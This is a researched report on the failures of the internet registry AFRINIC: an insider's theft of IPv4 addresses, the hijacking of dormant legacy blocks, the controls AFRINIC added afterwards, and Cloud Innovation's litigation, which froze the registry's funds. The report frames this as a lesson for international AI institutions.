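# How technical stewardship bodies fail under insider theft, capture and litigation, and lessons for international AI institutions

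## What technical stewardship bodies do and how internet registries are organised

The African Network Information Centre, or AFRINIC, is a non-profit company in Mauritius that gives out internet addresses to network operators across Africa and keeps the public record of who holds them. It has more than 2,000 members. From 2022 it had no board with enough directors to take valid decisions, according to a communiqué that AFRINIC (2025) issued jointly with its receiver (a person a court appoints to run a company's affairs for a limited purpose). The members elected a new board only in September 2025. The main cause of the gap was a series of lawsuits that one member, an address-leasing company named Cloud Innovation, brought in the Mauritian courts. Cloud Innovation started 32 of the 59 proceedings up to October 2023 on AFRINIC's *Court Cases* list, and the rest came from a range of parties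 including other companies, former officers and AFRINIC itself. One member could do so much damage partly because of how valuable the addresses had become and partly because of the kind of company AFRINIC is.

AFRINIC is one example of a technical stewardship body, an organisation that runs a shared technical register, standard or test on behalf of parties who do not own it. Those parties are often competitors or rival states, but they accept a common body because a register works only if everybody consults the same one. If two registries gave the same address to two different networks, neither entry would be of much use. The body is often small, but what it manages can be worth many times its budget.

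Insider theft, capture and paralysis differ from ordinary incompetence, such as late accounts, lost files or bad software. Insider theft occurs when staff or officers deliberately misuse their authorised access to take or sell what the body holds in trust. The thief may be the person who knows the system best. Capture is control over a body's decisions by one interested party, which may gain it through votes, appointments, money or courts. A captured body can still work efficiently, but it serves that party's interests. Legal capture is capture through court orders, company-law rights or a court-appointed officer. Paralysis occurs when a body still exists but cannot lawfully take decisions, appoint officers or spend money, even if its staff know what needs to be done. This can happen when too few directors remain to make a quorum (the minimum number for a valid decision).

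### Why internet addresses have a price

An IP address is the number that networks use to work out where to deliver data. In the older format, IPv4, an address has 32 binary digits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. Engineers count them in blocks. The addresses in a "/8" block share their first 8 digits and differ in the other 24, so the block holds 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, addresses. A /16 holds 65,536 and a /24 holds 256. According to APNIC Labs' *IPv4 Address Report*, just under 221 of the 256 /8 blocks in IPv4, or about 3.7 billion addresses, are available for the public internet, and the rest are reserved.

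Around 1992, the engineers who set internet standards saw that IPv4 would not provide enough addresses, as APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) recounts, and they designed a successor, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. But IPv6 equipment cannot communicate directly with IPv4 equipment. Networks that adopted IPv6 still needed IPv4 addresses to reach those that had not, so demand for IPv4 addresses kept growing. Operators stretched the supply with network address translation, which lets many devices share one public address and now connects about 30 billion devices through some 3 billion addresses. This eased the shortage but did not end it. The central stock of IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011, and the regional stocks were largely gone by the end of 2021.

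After that, a network that wanted more addresses generally had to buy them from one that had spare ones, and a market developed with brokers and published prices. An address cost a little under $10 before 2016 and between $45 and $60 by the end of 2021. Then the big cloud companies, especially Amazon, had the addresses they wanted and stopped buying. By January 2026 APNIC found a mean price of $22, with one block of 262,144 addresses selling for $9 each.

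The average price of an IPv4 address depends on how it is calculated. Akdeniz's *IPv4 Market Report* (2026) gives $20.04 for the first half of 2026, but it also lists 5.0 million addresses as sold for $58.5 million, which is less than $12 each. The higher figure apparently gives every sale equal weight, and large blocks sell at a discount. Prices have risen since the spring, according to the monthly notes in IPv4.Global's *IPv4 Pricing Data*, and CircleID's *October 2026 IPv4 Market Report* (2026) reports increases across all block sizes, though brokers have an interest in urging buyers not to wait. A /16, an ordinary holding for a large organisation, would sell for around a million dollars.

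### What a registry entry controls

An internet registry maintains a public database, searchable through a service called WHOIS, that shows which organisation holds the right to use each block of addresses. The registry carries no traffic, and networks find one another through the Border Gateway Protocol. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks it can deliver to, the neighbours pass the announcement on, and every operator decides for itself which announcements to accept.

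Registry records can differ greatly from what is routed on the internet. By APNIC's count, about 16% of allocated addresses are not announced in the routing system. The US Department of Defense received seven /8 blocks, well over 100 million addresses, in the internet's early days, but they were not announced in bulk until 2021. The records also don't reliably show where addresses are used, because the country code generally follows the holder's corporate home. The Seychelles has 68.5 registered IPv4 addresses per inhabitant, against a world average of 0.45. Cloud Innovation's owner set the company up there, and its holding of nearly 7 million addresses would account for most of the country's 7.5 million.

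Operators still commonly check the registry's record before they agree to carry a customer's block of addresses, and a careful buyer will pay for a block only if the registry will put it in the buyer's name. Registries also issue cryptographic certificates that let a holder state which network may announce its block, and operators who check these statements discard announcements that conflict with them. If a registry deletes an entry, the network can keep running at first, but the holder has no proof of its right to the block, and its customers' connections depend on whether thousands of other operators go on accepting the announcements.

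### The gap between the fee and the price

Registries developed when addresses were plentiful, and they allocated them according to need. AFRINIC's constitution (2020) still requires an applicant to justify its need for addresses, sign a contract and pay a fee. The fee pays for running the registry and is unrelated to the addresses' market price.

This did little harm while every registry still had unused addresses. But from the start of 2015 until March 2017, only AFRINIC had a large pool of unused IPv4 addresses to give members on these terms, according to a 2021 account by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Cloud Innovation obtained its addresses around 2016. It paid AFRINIC about $10,000 a year in fees, roughly a seventh of a cent per address, and leased addresses for $2 to $3 each per year to customers who were apparently mostly in China. Leasing all of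 its addresses at $2 would have brought in about $14 million a year. Selling them at the 2021 price of $30 each would have brought in about $200 million.

Selling addresses outside the region was harder than leasing them. The *Internet Number Resource Status Report* (2026) from the NRO, the organisation through which the regional registries act together, shows no transfers between AFRINIC and any other registry. A lease needs no transfer, because the registered holder stays the same and only the routing announcement changes. Addresses obtained cheaply inside the region could therefore be leased at higher prices outside it without any change to AFRINIC's records.

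The gap also attracted people outside Africa. In North America, Amir Golestan and his company, Micfo, invented a string of firms with false officers and websites, and obtained 757,760 addresses worth around $10 million before the regional registry recovered them. Golestan lied on the forms, whereas nobody has shown that Cloud Innovation did. Both cases arose in a system where an employee grants addresses worth millions on the strength of an application.

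The Internet Governance Project blames the rule itself. It argues that restricting African addresses to the region and pricing them far below the market was bound to attract arbitrage, and that AFRINIC's remaining stock was tiny compared with what the continent would need. *AfriNIC* (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), a student research report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, cites an opposing 2011 warning by Weber and Heinrich that putting a price on addresses would encourage hoarding and shut out small operators, especially in developing regions. That concern is real and may well justify cheap allocation to newcomers, but cheap allocation does not make a registry safer, because the gap between its price and the market price is what makes it worth robbing or suing. At the end of 2025, AFRINIC had about 774,000 addresses available and another 4.5 million in reserve, worth more than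 $60 million even at $12 each.

### From IANA to the member

Internet addresses are handed down a chain that starts with the IANA functions, the work of maintaining the internet's top-level registers of domain names, address blocks and protocol numbers. ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates domain names, is responsible for these functions, and its affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, carries them out. The United States government oversaw these functions until 2016. According to IANA's *Governance* page, a service level agreement between ICANN and the five regional internet registries (RIRs) sets the terms for the work on address blocks.

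IANA passed blocks to the RIRs, the RIRs allocated smaller ones to their members, and members that run networks assigned addresses to their customers. IANA now has only three IPv4 /24 blocks left, or 768 addresses, which cannot be divided equally among the five RIRs.

| Registry | Region | /8 blocks from IANA | /8 blocks managed, June 2026 | Share of managed space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFRINIC | Africa and the Indian Ocean | 4 | 7.23 | 3.3% |
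| APNIC | Asia-Pacific | 45 | 53.18 | 24.1% |
| ARIN | United States, Canada, parts of the Caribbean | 36 | 98.40 | 44.6% |
| LACNIC | Latin America, rest of the Caribbean | 9 | 10.89 | 4.9% |
| RIPE NCC | Europe, Middle East, Central Asia | 35 | 50.97 | 23.1% |

The shares are calculated from the NRO's block counts. AFRINIC is usually said to have about 2% of IPv4 space, which is consistent with the four blocks it received from IANA. The larger figure of 3.3% also includes older allocations to African organisations, mostly made before AFRINIC existed, whose records it now keeps. By either measure it is the smallest of the five registries, and Cloud Innovation alone holds nearly 6% of the addresses AFRINIC manages.

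AFRINIC was also the last regional registry to be established. African network engineers met in Cotonou, Benin, in 1998 to plan it, so that the continent would no longer depend on registries elsewhere, and ICANN accredited it in 2005. Its founders made it a Mauritian private company limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shares, and its members promise to pay a fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. At AFRINIC the sum is 500 Mauritian rupees, or roughly ten US dollars. AFRINIC's constitution forbids it to pay its members any profit.

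This legal form is cheap and common among non-profits. As Barhoumi and colleagues stress, it also places a body with a continental task under one country's domestic law, without the jurisdictional immunity that keeps many international organisations out of national courts. No treaty protects the body, and a Mauritian judge can freeze its accounts or appoint a receiver to run it, as with any local company.

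### Resource members and registered members

The word "member" has two main meanings at AFRINIC, and much of the litigation turns on the difference.

A resource member is in substance a customer: a network operator or other organisation that has justified its need for addresses, signed the Registration Service Agreement (RSA), which is the contract that sets the conditions for holding them, and paid its fees. A registered member is a director. On taking office each director, like the chief executive, becomes a member in the sense of Mauritius's Companies Act 2001 and takes on the 500-rupee guarantee. The status ends when the director leaves office. (There are also associate members, who may attend meetings only as observers.)

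Since only directors are registered members, on a plain reading of its constitution a company whose directors' terms have all expired has no one left on its statutory register of members. An outsider added to the register at that point might be the only registered member.

Resource members are customers, but the constitution also gives them votes alongside the registered members. They can vote to elect directors, adopt the accounts, appoint the auditor and, with a 75% majority, amend the constitution or put the company into liquidation. There are over 2,000 resource members and only a handful of directors, so resource members hold nearly all the votes. Under the Companies Act, an "entitled person" is a shareholder or anyone else on whom a company's constitution confers any of a shareholder's rights and powers. In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius accepted that Cloud Innovation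 was an entitled person and, at its request, appointed a receiver. Cloud Innovation, a customer, therefore had something close to a shareholder's standing in court without needing to be a registered member.

Cloud Innovation also wants to be entered in AFRINIC's register of members. It petitioned for a change to the register as early as May 2021, and the matter was still in dispute in December 2026. *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* (Williams, 2026) reports an official extract of 28 October that shows the company as a member from 9 October, with a guarantee of zero rupees, and a legal notice from the receiver demanding the company's removal. Both sides rely on the same court order of 11 June 2025. Cloud Innovation reads it as obliging AFRINIC to record it as a member, while AFRINIC has cited it as proof that the receiver corrected a wrong classification.

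AFRINIC wants to settle the point in its rules. Its *Proposed Amended Constitution*, a 2026 draft, would make the statutory register conclusive evidence of who is a registered member and make a resource member's relationship with the company contractual. But resource members in good standing would keep their votes on the accounts, the auditor and liquidation. Those votes look very much like a shareholder's powers, so the argument that won in September 2023 would still have some support.

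## The insider theft of addresses at AFRINIC

One of the people who exploited the gap between AFRINIC's fees and the market price worked for AFRINIC. In its *WHOIS Database Accuracy Report*, an audit of the IPv4 blocks it administers published in January 2021, AFRINIC (2021) concluded that 2,371,584 addresses had passed from its unissued stock to organisations with no right to them. Another 1,799,168 addresses, which African organisations had held since before the regional registries existed, appeared compromised because someone had changed their records on doubtful authority. Together these made 4,170,752 addresses, about a quarter of a /8.

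### How the theft came to light

AFRINIC says it discovered the theft in about March 2019, when it learned of suspicious activity involving several of its address blocks from an order of the Supreme Court of Mauritius. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had applied for the order. A preliminary internal inquiry suggested that staff might have colluded with outsiders. In July 2019 the board commissioned an investigation with help from APNIC, AFRINIC's counterpart in the Asia-Pacific region.

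By then Ron Guilmette, a freelance researcher in California who hunts spammers, had been raising the alarm for years. He had been tracking blocks of African addresses since 2016, after they turned up with marketing firms on other continents. He later wrote that he had reported this to a mailing list for North American network operators in 2016 and 2017 and that nobody had listened. He also posted to one of AFRINIC's lists in November 2016, more than two years before the court order. In July 2019 he began to investigate in earnest, working with Jan Vermeulen, a journalist at the South African technology site MyBroadband, which ran an article on the affair on 1 September 2019 and a longer one in December. According to Guilmette, nobody from AFRINIC ever asked him a question.

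APNIC delivered its findings in December 2019, and AFRINIC then dismissed an employee for abusing his privileges as a hostmaster, a staff member who evaluates requests for addresses. AFRINIC found that he had moved addresses from its stock to a private company he owned and controlled, which had then sold them. It reported him to the police and told its members in early 2020 that the Mauritian police had opened an investigation.

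Nine months after the court order, the employee had resigned but was still working out the notice he gave in October. In early December, Guilmette wrote in the mailing-list thread *Massive prefix theft in AFRINIC* (2019) that he did not know whether the employee could still edit the database.

### Addresses from the unused pool

Normally a hostmaster checks each request, AFRINIC sends an invoice, and the block goes into the WHOIS database only after the payment and signed contract arrive. The addresses stolen from the pool appeared in the database under five names without any of these steps to justify them.

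| Organisation listed as holder | Addresses | Status in December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber Grid Inc | 1,048,576 | Pending |
| CGHB | 466,944 | Reclaimed |
| ITC | 364,544 | Reclaimed |
| LogicWeb Inc | 262,144 | Pending |
| Link Data Group | 229,376 | Reclaimed |
| Total | 2,371,584 | 1,060,864 reclaimed, 1,310,720 pending |

AFRINIC "reclaims" a block by deleting its entry from the WHOIS database. It then quarantines the addresses for 12 months before it can issue them again.

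Whoever made the false entries for the reclaimed blocks attached hundreds of thousands of addresses to organisations already in the database, which probably attracted less attention than creating new ones would have. CGHB and Link Data had each held a single block of 256 addresses since before AFRINIC existed, and ITC's entry used the identifier of an earlier holder called Afriq Access. Some of the stolen addresses came from an obscure collection of scattered, unassigned fragments that AFRINIC received in 2010, when the five registries shared out these leftovers. AFRINIC checked the rest of that collection and found no further thefts.

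Somebody falsely gave "legacy" status to at least 458,752 of the stolen pool addresses, covering all of LogicWeb's holding and three of Fiber Grid's blocks. This status is for addresses issued before the regional registries existed, and it exempts their holders from AFRINIC's fees and contract. AFRINIC's billing system skips legacy addresses, so these blocks produced no unpaid invoices that might have alerted an accountant. The label also made the blocks easier to sell, since a buyer could take over legacy space without signing AFRINIC's contract.

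AFRINIC received copies of some of the sale agreements. It maintains that the buyers cannot be the rightful holders because the addresses were stolen. But a buyer who checked the public register before paying would have found that it supported the seller's story. The audit's mention of Fiber Grid and LogicWeb is therefore not evidence that either took part in the theft.

### Dormant legacy blocks

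The 1,799,168 compromised legacy addresses were genuine legacy space, and most of the organisations listed as their original holders were South African. They included a bank, a chemicals company, a provincial education department and the City of Cape Town. ARIN, the North American registry, inherited the records of early holders when it formed in 1997. In 2005 it passed the African records to AFRINIC without email addresses or phone numbers. Many holders had since merged, changed their names or closed, and some probably did not know they had any IP addresses.

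The takeovers mainly affected address blocks that nobody was announcing on the internet. AFRINIC's findings suggest the following sequence. Someone registered a new domain whose name matched the old holder's. Between 2012 and 2015, the contact details in the WHOIS record changed to an email address at that domain. Anyone who wrote to the listed contact, including AFRINIC, would then reach the new party, who looked like the original organisation. When the block was sold, the seller passed on the email domain and apparently the password for the "maintainer", the database object that controls who may edit a record. Some blocks changed hands several times without AFRINIC being told.

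The domains' recent registration dates exposed the scheme, because an organisation that had held its addresses since the early 1990s was unlikely to have a new domain.

By December 2020 AFRINIC had sorted the compromised legacy addresses into three groups:

| Outcome | Addresses | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated | 394,496 | Moved to a parent company after checks on its documents |
| Reversed | 467,968 | AFRINIC undid the suspect changes |
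| Disputed | 936,704 | Locked until the rightful holder is known |
| Total | 1,799,168 | |

These headline figures appear to leave out one block. The audit's block-by-block table and chart list 1,002,240 unresolved addresses, which is 65,536 more, or exactly one /16. On that count, the legacy total would be 1,864,704. The difference is small, but it shows that AFRINIC had not fully reconciled its published figures even after a year of auditing.

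AFRINIC states that the pool addresses were misappropriated, but says only that the legacy addresses "appeared to have been compromised", which is a weaker claim than theft. Press reports of four million stolen addresses include both groups.

### What the addresses were worth

IPv4 addresses sold for $15 to $25 each in late 2019, according to Krebs on Security's *The Great $50M African IP Address Heist* (2019). At those prices, the pool addresses would have been worth $36 million to $59 million and the legacy addresses $27 million to $45 million, for a total of $63 million to $104 million. Large blocks usually sell at a discount, so the sellers could probably have got closer to the lower total.

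Other estimates from the time fall within or close to this range. Before AFRINIC had finished counting, Guilmette valued the addresses he had traced by December 2019 at more than $50 million. Bizcommunity's *4 million IP addresses worth R1.3bn have been stolen, SA companies impacted* repeats MyBroadband's later valuation of the full four million at 1.3 billion rand, roughly $88 million at the exchange rate MyBroadband had used a year earlier. Nobody has published what the sellers received.

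AFRINIC reported $5.5 million in membership fees for 2020. Even at the lowest price, the addresses were worth eleven times that amount.

### AFRINIC's findings and the press allegations

AFRINIC's audit does not name the dismissed hostmaster. The press identified him as Ernest Byaruhanga, the second person AFRINIC hired and also its policy coordinator. Daily Monitor's *Mauritian police probe Ugandan over internet scam* reported that AFRINIC dismissed him after a disciplinary hearing on 13 December 2019. A police officer told the newspaper that AFRINIC's complaint named only Byaruhanga and alleged offences under Mauritius's Computer Misuse and Cybercrime Act.

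Journalists and Guilmette went further than AFRINIC. According to Krebs on Security, Ugandan government documents showed that Byaruhanga had registered a company called ipv4leasing after joining AFRINIC, and old records linked its website to at least six blocks that had once belonged to ITC. The anti-spam group Spamhaus had traced large amounts of junk mail to those addresses in 2013. The Daily Monitor named three other Ugandan companies registered in his name that it said were involved in the transactions. Byaruhanga did not respond to Krebs on Security's request for comment, and the Daily Monitor could not obtain one.

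AFRINIC's finding that the hostmaster sold its addresses through his own company is consistent with these reports, but AFRINIC did not name the company or say how many of the 2.4 million pool addresses went through it. The finding came from an internal disciplinary process, which usually requires less proof than a criminal court. The police inquiry was still open in January 2021. AFRINIC's list of court cases, which runs into late 2025, includes no prosecution of the former hostmaster. This is only weak evidence that he was not prosecuted, since the state would bring such a case and AFRINIC need not be a party to it.

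There is even less evidence about who took the legacy blocks. In *AFRINIC IP Block Thefts*, Guilmette (2020) alleged that two men, one of them the businessman Elad Cohen, had registered the look-alike domains and altered the contact records. AFRINIC confirmed that such domains existed, but its audit did not identify who had registered them. Guilmette also pointed out that AFRINIC had not explained how an outsider could have changed so many records. He had told Krebs on Security that he first suspected an insider because somebody appeared to have altered official AFRINIC documents to change the ownership of blocks that once belonged to Infoplan, a defunct South African company. Infoplan's main block, of 262,144 addresses, accounts for more than a quarter of the disputed legacy space.

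Outsiders may have made some of the suspicious contact changes of 2012 to 2015 without inside help. AFRINIC says that since August 2017 it has ensured that every object in its database has a maintainer, including the objects that hold contact details. This implies that some objects had none before then, so an outsider might have been able to edit a contact record.

### Why the controls missed it

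AFRINIC has not published exactly what a hostmaster's account could do, but the restrictions it introduced later suggest that one person could assess a request, create the entry and edit it afterwards without a colleague's approval. The other checks depended on paperwork that the thefts did not produce. When auditors reviewed the records of 2,824 address blocks issued between 2005 and 2019, they found nine with no ticket, the file AFRINIC opens for each request. All nine had gone to Fiber Grid in 2012 and 2013. Comparing the database with the tickets would have exposed them at any time in the next six years, but it seems nobody did.

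The thefts were hard to detect because the victims were unlikely to notice a loss. The pool addresses belonged only to AFRINIC, whose own records were false. The legacy blocks belonged to organisations that were not using them, many of which no longer existed. Legacy holders had signed no contract obliging them to keep their details current, and AFRINIC sent them no annual bill that might have come back undelivered. Few had asked AFRINIC to update a record since 2005.

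Guilmette found what AFRINIC missed partly because he looked at who was using the addresses and asked how they had obtained them, whereas the registry looked at its own records, which the thieves had already altered. Bill Woodcock, who runs the internet research group Packet Clearing House, told Krebs on Security that staff at other regional registries had also sold addresses illicitly, but had usually lost their jobs after one or a few deals. He called the AFRINIC case the longest-running one alleged so far.

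### The new controls

AFRINIC adopted a fraud and corruption policy in June 2019, and a year later it opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers that an outside company hosts. The changes to the database itself matter more:

- Staff now sign each change to a record with a personal cryptographic key, so AFRINIC can trace an edit to the person who made it.
- Access depends on a person's role. If a change is beyond the registration staff's permissions, it goes to the database manager, and a manager or department head must approve it.
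- A senior staff member reviews every request before AFRINIC issues the invoice.
- Automated daily reports compare the public WHOIS database with MyAFRINIC, the internal registry, and compare AFRINIC's inventory files with its published statistics.
- Staff check when a contact's email domain was registered, and verify company details where a public register exists.

The senior review would not have stopped the thefts from the pool, because a false entry with no request behind it would never have reached the reviewer. The daily comparison of WHOIS with MyAFRINIC finds only mismatches, so it would miss a false entry that an insider made in both. The signing keys and the limits on access are probably more useful, since they make it harder for an insider to act alone or anonymously. When AFRINIC published the audit, it had yet to introduce a further policy on approving and tracing changes.

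Legacy space remained a weak point because AFRINIC could recommend that holders update their details but could not require it. AFRINIC left wider reform to its community. It pointed out that other registries had invited legacy holders to sign contracts without giving up their rights, which improved the registries' data and made the blocks harder to hijack. ARIN and the European registry, RIPE NCC, both have such programmes.

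### Recovery and the lawsuits

By December 2020 AFRINIC had reclaimed, reversed or consolidated 1.9 million of the 4.2 million addresses, or about 46%. In August, Echeberría (2020), in *Misappropriation of IP addresses in the AFRINIC region*, had congratulated AFRINIC on recovering a third and thought it feasible to recover the rest. Guilmette was much less impressed, complaining in November that AFRINIC was still directing part of the domain name system for several disputed legacy blocks to servers that the suspected thieves controlled.

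AFRINIC admitted that it was slow to reverse changes to legacy records. If its enquiries went unanswered, it restored the old entry and locked it. If two parties claimed the same block, it froze the record, added a public warning, and waited for them to settle or for a competent authority to decide. The claimants to three /16 blocks in the name of Wooltru, a South African retail group, reached an agreement, but the dispute over a /16 registered to South Africa's Atomic Energy Board had not been resolved.

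Deleting a record did not necessarily take the addresses out of use. *The Great AFRINIC Heist*, a message to a European operators' list, complained that networks were still routing much of the reclaimed space. This gap between records and routing has caused trouble since. In an undated notice, AFRINIC reported that someone had announced parts of a reserved block of about a million addresses without permission, apparently with the help of false data in a public routing registry. AFRINIC learned of this from ARIN, so an outsider again noticed first. AFRINIC's tighter controls on WHOIS do not prevent this kind of misuse, which requires no change to its records.

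In June 2020 Cohen and two companies, Afri Holdings and Netstyle A., asked the Supreme Court of Mauritius for an injunction requiring AFRINIC to restore the addresses it had reclaimed and to stop recovering more. The court did not grant one, but the case stayed open for three years. During that time AFRINIC was prepared to keep the reclaimed addresses in quarantine beyond the usual 12 months, so the lawsuit could delay their reuse even without an injunction. The City of Cape Town obtained permission to intervene. AFRINIC had restored a /16 to the city's name, and a win for the applicants might have put that registration at risk.

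According to AFRINIC's list of cases, the applicants asked to withdraw their application in June 2023, and the court set it aside and ordered them to pay costs. This was a victory for AFRINIC, but because the applicants withdrew, the case did not settle whether someone who buys stolen addresses in good faith has any right to keep them.

In January 2021, within weeks of the audit, AFRINIC deleted the WHOIS entry for LogicWeb's block of 262,144 addresses, one of the two pending pool cases. The entry had carried a notice about a police investigation, and the mailing-list message *196.52.0.0/14 revoked, cleanup efforts needed* recorded its deletion. LogicWeb applied for an injunction on 5 February, failed to get it and withdrew in October 2021 with costs against it. It then filed three more claims, which AFRINIC still listed as ongoing in March 2026. AFRINIC lists no lawsuit with Fiber Grid,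 whose holding was four times as large, and it is unclear whether AFRINIC ever recovered those addresses.

In 2020 AFRINIC looked beyond the stolen blocks and audited members that had obtained their addresses through the normal procedure. Holen recounts that Cloud Innovation was one of them. The Internet Governance Project considers the pursuit of that company an overreaction by AFRINIC to its own earlier problems.

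## Cloud Innovation's lawsuits and the freezing of AFRINIC's money

AFRINIC issued Cloud Innovation two /12 and two /11 address blocks between July 2013 and September 2016 (Curran 2021, *AFRINIC And The Stability Of The Internet Number Registry System*). They contain 6,291,456 addresses, so the Internet Governance Project's figure of nearly 7 million is somewhat high, and the company's share of the space AFRINIC manages is closer to 5% than to 6%.

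In 2013 Cloud Innovation's owner, Lu Heng, applied to ARIN for more than a million addresses through another company, Outside Heaven, and ARIN refused. According to John Curran, who runs ARIN, Lu repeatedly declined to supply information, and what he did supply was misleading and inconsistent. Curran openly sided with AFRINIC, so his account is not neutral. But AFRINIC issued Lu's first block of addresses in July of that year, which suggests that its checks were looser than ARIN's, unless Lu gave it better answers.

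### Two readings of the contract

In June 2020 AFRINIC told Cloud Innovation in writing that its addresses did not seem to be used as registered. The company disputed this in July. On 10 March 2021 AFRINIC's chief executive, Eddy Kayihura, sent the company a formal letter, *IPv4 Number Resources Allocated to Cloud Innovation Ltd* (2021), alleging several breaches of the RSA and AFRINIC's other rules. His main complaint was that the services running on the addresses originated outside Africa. He also alleged that the company's records were inconsistent, that its use no longer matched the need stated in its application, and that it had failed to report the change.

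Kayihura gave the company until 12 April to submit a "change request" with details of how and in which countries it used its blocks, and what it planned to do with the unused space over the next eight months. AFRINIC would then decide "in its sole discretion" whether to end the contract and take the addresses back.

AFRINIC based the regional limit on section 6 of its bylaws, which defines members as organisations that originate services within its region. Cloud Innovation replied that section 6 only sets out who qualifies for each type of membership and does not govern how members use addresses. The company's reading seems stronger, since a condition for joining does not obviously apply to every address a member later receives.

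The two sides also disagreed about AFRINIC's "soft landing" policy, its rules for rationing the last of its IPv4 stock. Kayihura read it as an exception to a general ban on using addresses outside Africa, because holders could use some of the addresses issued under it there for connections back to the continent. Cloud Innovation read it as the only source of any regional limit. On that reading, the limit covers only addresses issued after March 2017, six months after AFRINIC issued the company's last block.

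AFRINIC has a stronger argument in the RSA itself. Under clause 6(d)(iii), a member agrees to use its addresses only within the "need" it justified in its application, and for no other purpose. The clause sets no geographical limit, so whether Cloud Innovation breached it depends on what the company wrote in its four applications. If it told AFRINIC that it would serve African networks and then leased the addresses to customers in China, it is hard to see how it complied with the contract. If it described a leasing business with Asian customers, AFRINIC was objecting in 2021 to a use it had approved in 2013. The courts did not consider that evidence in any of their 2021 and 2022 rulings.

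The Internet Governance Project thought AFRINIC might be within its rights, but that a strict reading of the clause would put nearly every member in breach, because network operators change how they use their addresses all the time. AFRINIC, unlike ARIN, also had no clear policy on how often it could review a member's holdings. Cloud Innovation made a similar objection in its public response, and added that AFRINIC had no business asking what Cloud Innovation's customers did. The Internet Governance Project also considered the remedy disproportionate. AFRINIC proposed to take back all of Cloud Innovation's addresses, as ARIN had done after Micfo's fraud, over only an alleged breach of a debatable policy.

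In *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC*, Lu argues more generally that a registry should record who holds each address and leave the holder alone. He writes that an IP address is only a number, which works because every network accepts that one holder uses it. He objects to the transfer policy that AFRINIC ratified on 4 February 2026, which forbids transfers of its IPv4 addresses out of the region. AFRINIC's staff had noted in their assessment that the policy would have little effect on revenue, because members could not leave for other registries.

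Lu is right that this gives AFRINIC a financial interest in keeping the restriction. But a policy from 2026 cannot show what his company agreed to in 2013, and a rule on transfers governs who holds an address, not where the holder uses it. His principle also applies better to addresses a company bought on the market than to those AFRINIC gave his company for a small fee. AFRINIC chose Cloud Innovation over other possible recipients because the company had stated a need, and a registry that only kept records would have had no way to choose.

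The website Blue Tech Wave (btw.media) has argued Cloud Innovation's side in hundreds of articles. According to CircleID's *The Misinformation War Over Africa’s Internet Registry*, a commentary by a critic of Lu, the site discloses that Lu's company, LARUS Ltd, owns it. Its articles are therefore advocacy by an interested party, not independent support for Lu's own arguments.

### Where the addresses are used

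Most of Cloud Innovation's customers are outside Africa. In March 2021 its own attorney told the Supreme Court of Mauritius that they were mainly in Asia, and named China Telecom and Baidu among them. Curran reported that the overwhelming majority of the addresses had not been used in Africa. An internet provider in South Africa announced whole blocks, but providers in Hong Kong and the United States announced smaller pieces of the same blocks. Routers prefer the announcement covering the smaller range, so most of the traffic went elsewhere.

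The latest measurements, from 24 October 2026, come from IPinfo, a company that locates IP addresses. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* reports that IPinfo detected 461,393 AFRINIC addresses in use outside the region, and that 375,808 of them, or 81%, were in Cloud Innovation's blocks. Those 375,808 are about 6% of the company's holding, and IPinfo's count does not show whether the rest are in Africa, idle or undetected. Emmanuel Vitus, who wrote the article, accepts that a location outside the region does not by itself prove a breach. Cloud Innovation could be serving an African customer through a machine in Hong Kong, though its own description of its business makes that unlikely for most of the 375,808 addresses.

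### From the breach letter to reinstatement

Cloud Innovation went to court on 24 March 2021, before the April deadline. On 29 March a Judge in Chambers, a single Supreme Court judge who handles urgent applications, made an interim order forbidding AFRINIC to end Cloud Innovation's membership while the application was pending.

AFRINIC objected that nobody had proper authority to speak for the company. An employee, Paul Lam, had sworn the main affidavit in Hong Kong, relying on a letter of authorisation signed by "Lu Heung" that did not state Lu's position. The company's Mauritian attorney had then gone beyond an attorney's role by adding evidence of her own, including the statement about its Asian customers. Under a Mauritian law of 1928, anyone using a power of attorney drawn up abroad must first deposit it with a notary in Mauritius, and Cloud Innovation had deposited none. In *Cloud Innovation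 Ltd v African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) Ltd* (2021), decided on 7 July, the judge set aside the application with costs for this reason, without considering the contract. The company partly blamed Mauritius's COVID lockdown, which had begun on the day of AFRINIC's letter.

AFRINIC's board met the next day and terminated the membership with immediate effect, allowing 90 days before AFRINIC would reclaim the addresses. The company learned of this just after midnight. Its next application, on 10 July, failed within a day, partly because the company had not told the judge whether it had ever answered AFRINIC's letter. It applied again on 13 July, and the judge barred AFRINIC from acting on the termination or reclaiming any addresses.

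AFRINIC did not comply at once. On 15 July it undertook in court to obey the order, and the judge discharged it in return. According to Cloud Innovation's *Litigations and Supreme Court Orders concerning AFRINIC* (2021), AFRINIC reinstated the company late that night, after a warning about contempt of court. The termination had lasted about a week.

### How the freeze worked

Cloud Innovation now had the protection it had asked for in March, but it also wanted damages. On 23 July it obtained provisional authority to attach up to $50 million in AFRINIC's accounts at two Mauritian banks. The procedure has four steps:

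1. A person who claims to be owed money swears an affidavit stating the debt, and asks a Judge in Chambers for authority to attach funds that a third party, such as a bank, holds for the debtor.
2. The judge may grant this provisionally without hearing the debtor, because a debtor who had warning might move the money.
3. The creditor serves the order on the bank, which blocks outgoing payments up to the stated sum.
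4. The creditor then asks the court to validate the attachment, and the debtor can ask the court to lift it or reduce the amount.

AFRINIC learned of the freeze from one of its banks. In a video to members, summarised in AFRINIC (2021), Kayihura said the bank's paperwork listed a debt of $50 million. No court had found that AFRINIC owed anything, and the figure was Cloud Innovation's own estimate of the damage AFRINIC had done to it.

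The creditor does take a risk. Beecher (2021) pointed out in *An update on the AfriNIC situation*, a post to a mailing list of North American network operators, that the court had authorised the company to freeze the money at its own "risks and perils". If the claim proved invalid, the company could be liable for the harm. But compensation would come only after another lawsuit, and a small organisation has to pay its staff in the meantime.

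Kayihura himself called the procedure normal, since many countries let creditors stop a debtor from hiding money. The Internet Governance Project thought freezing AFRINIC's money made little sense, because AFRINIC was not going to flee and Cloud Innovation could have collected from AFRINIC's assets after winning. An injunction was enough to protect Cloud Innovation's addresses.

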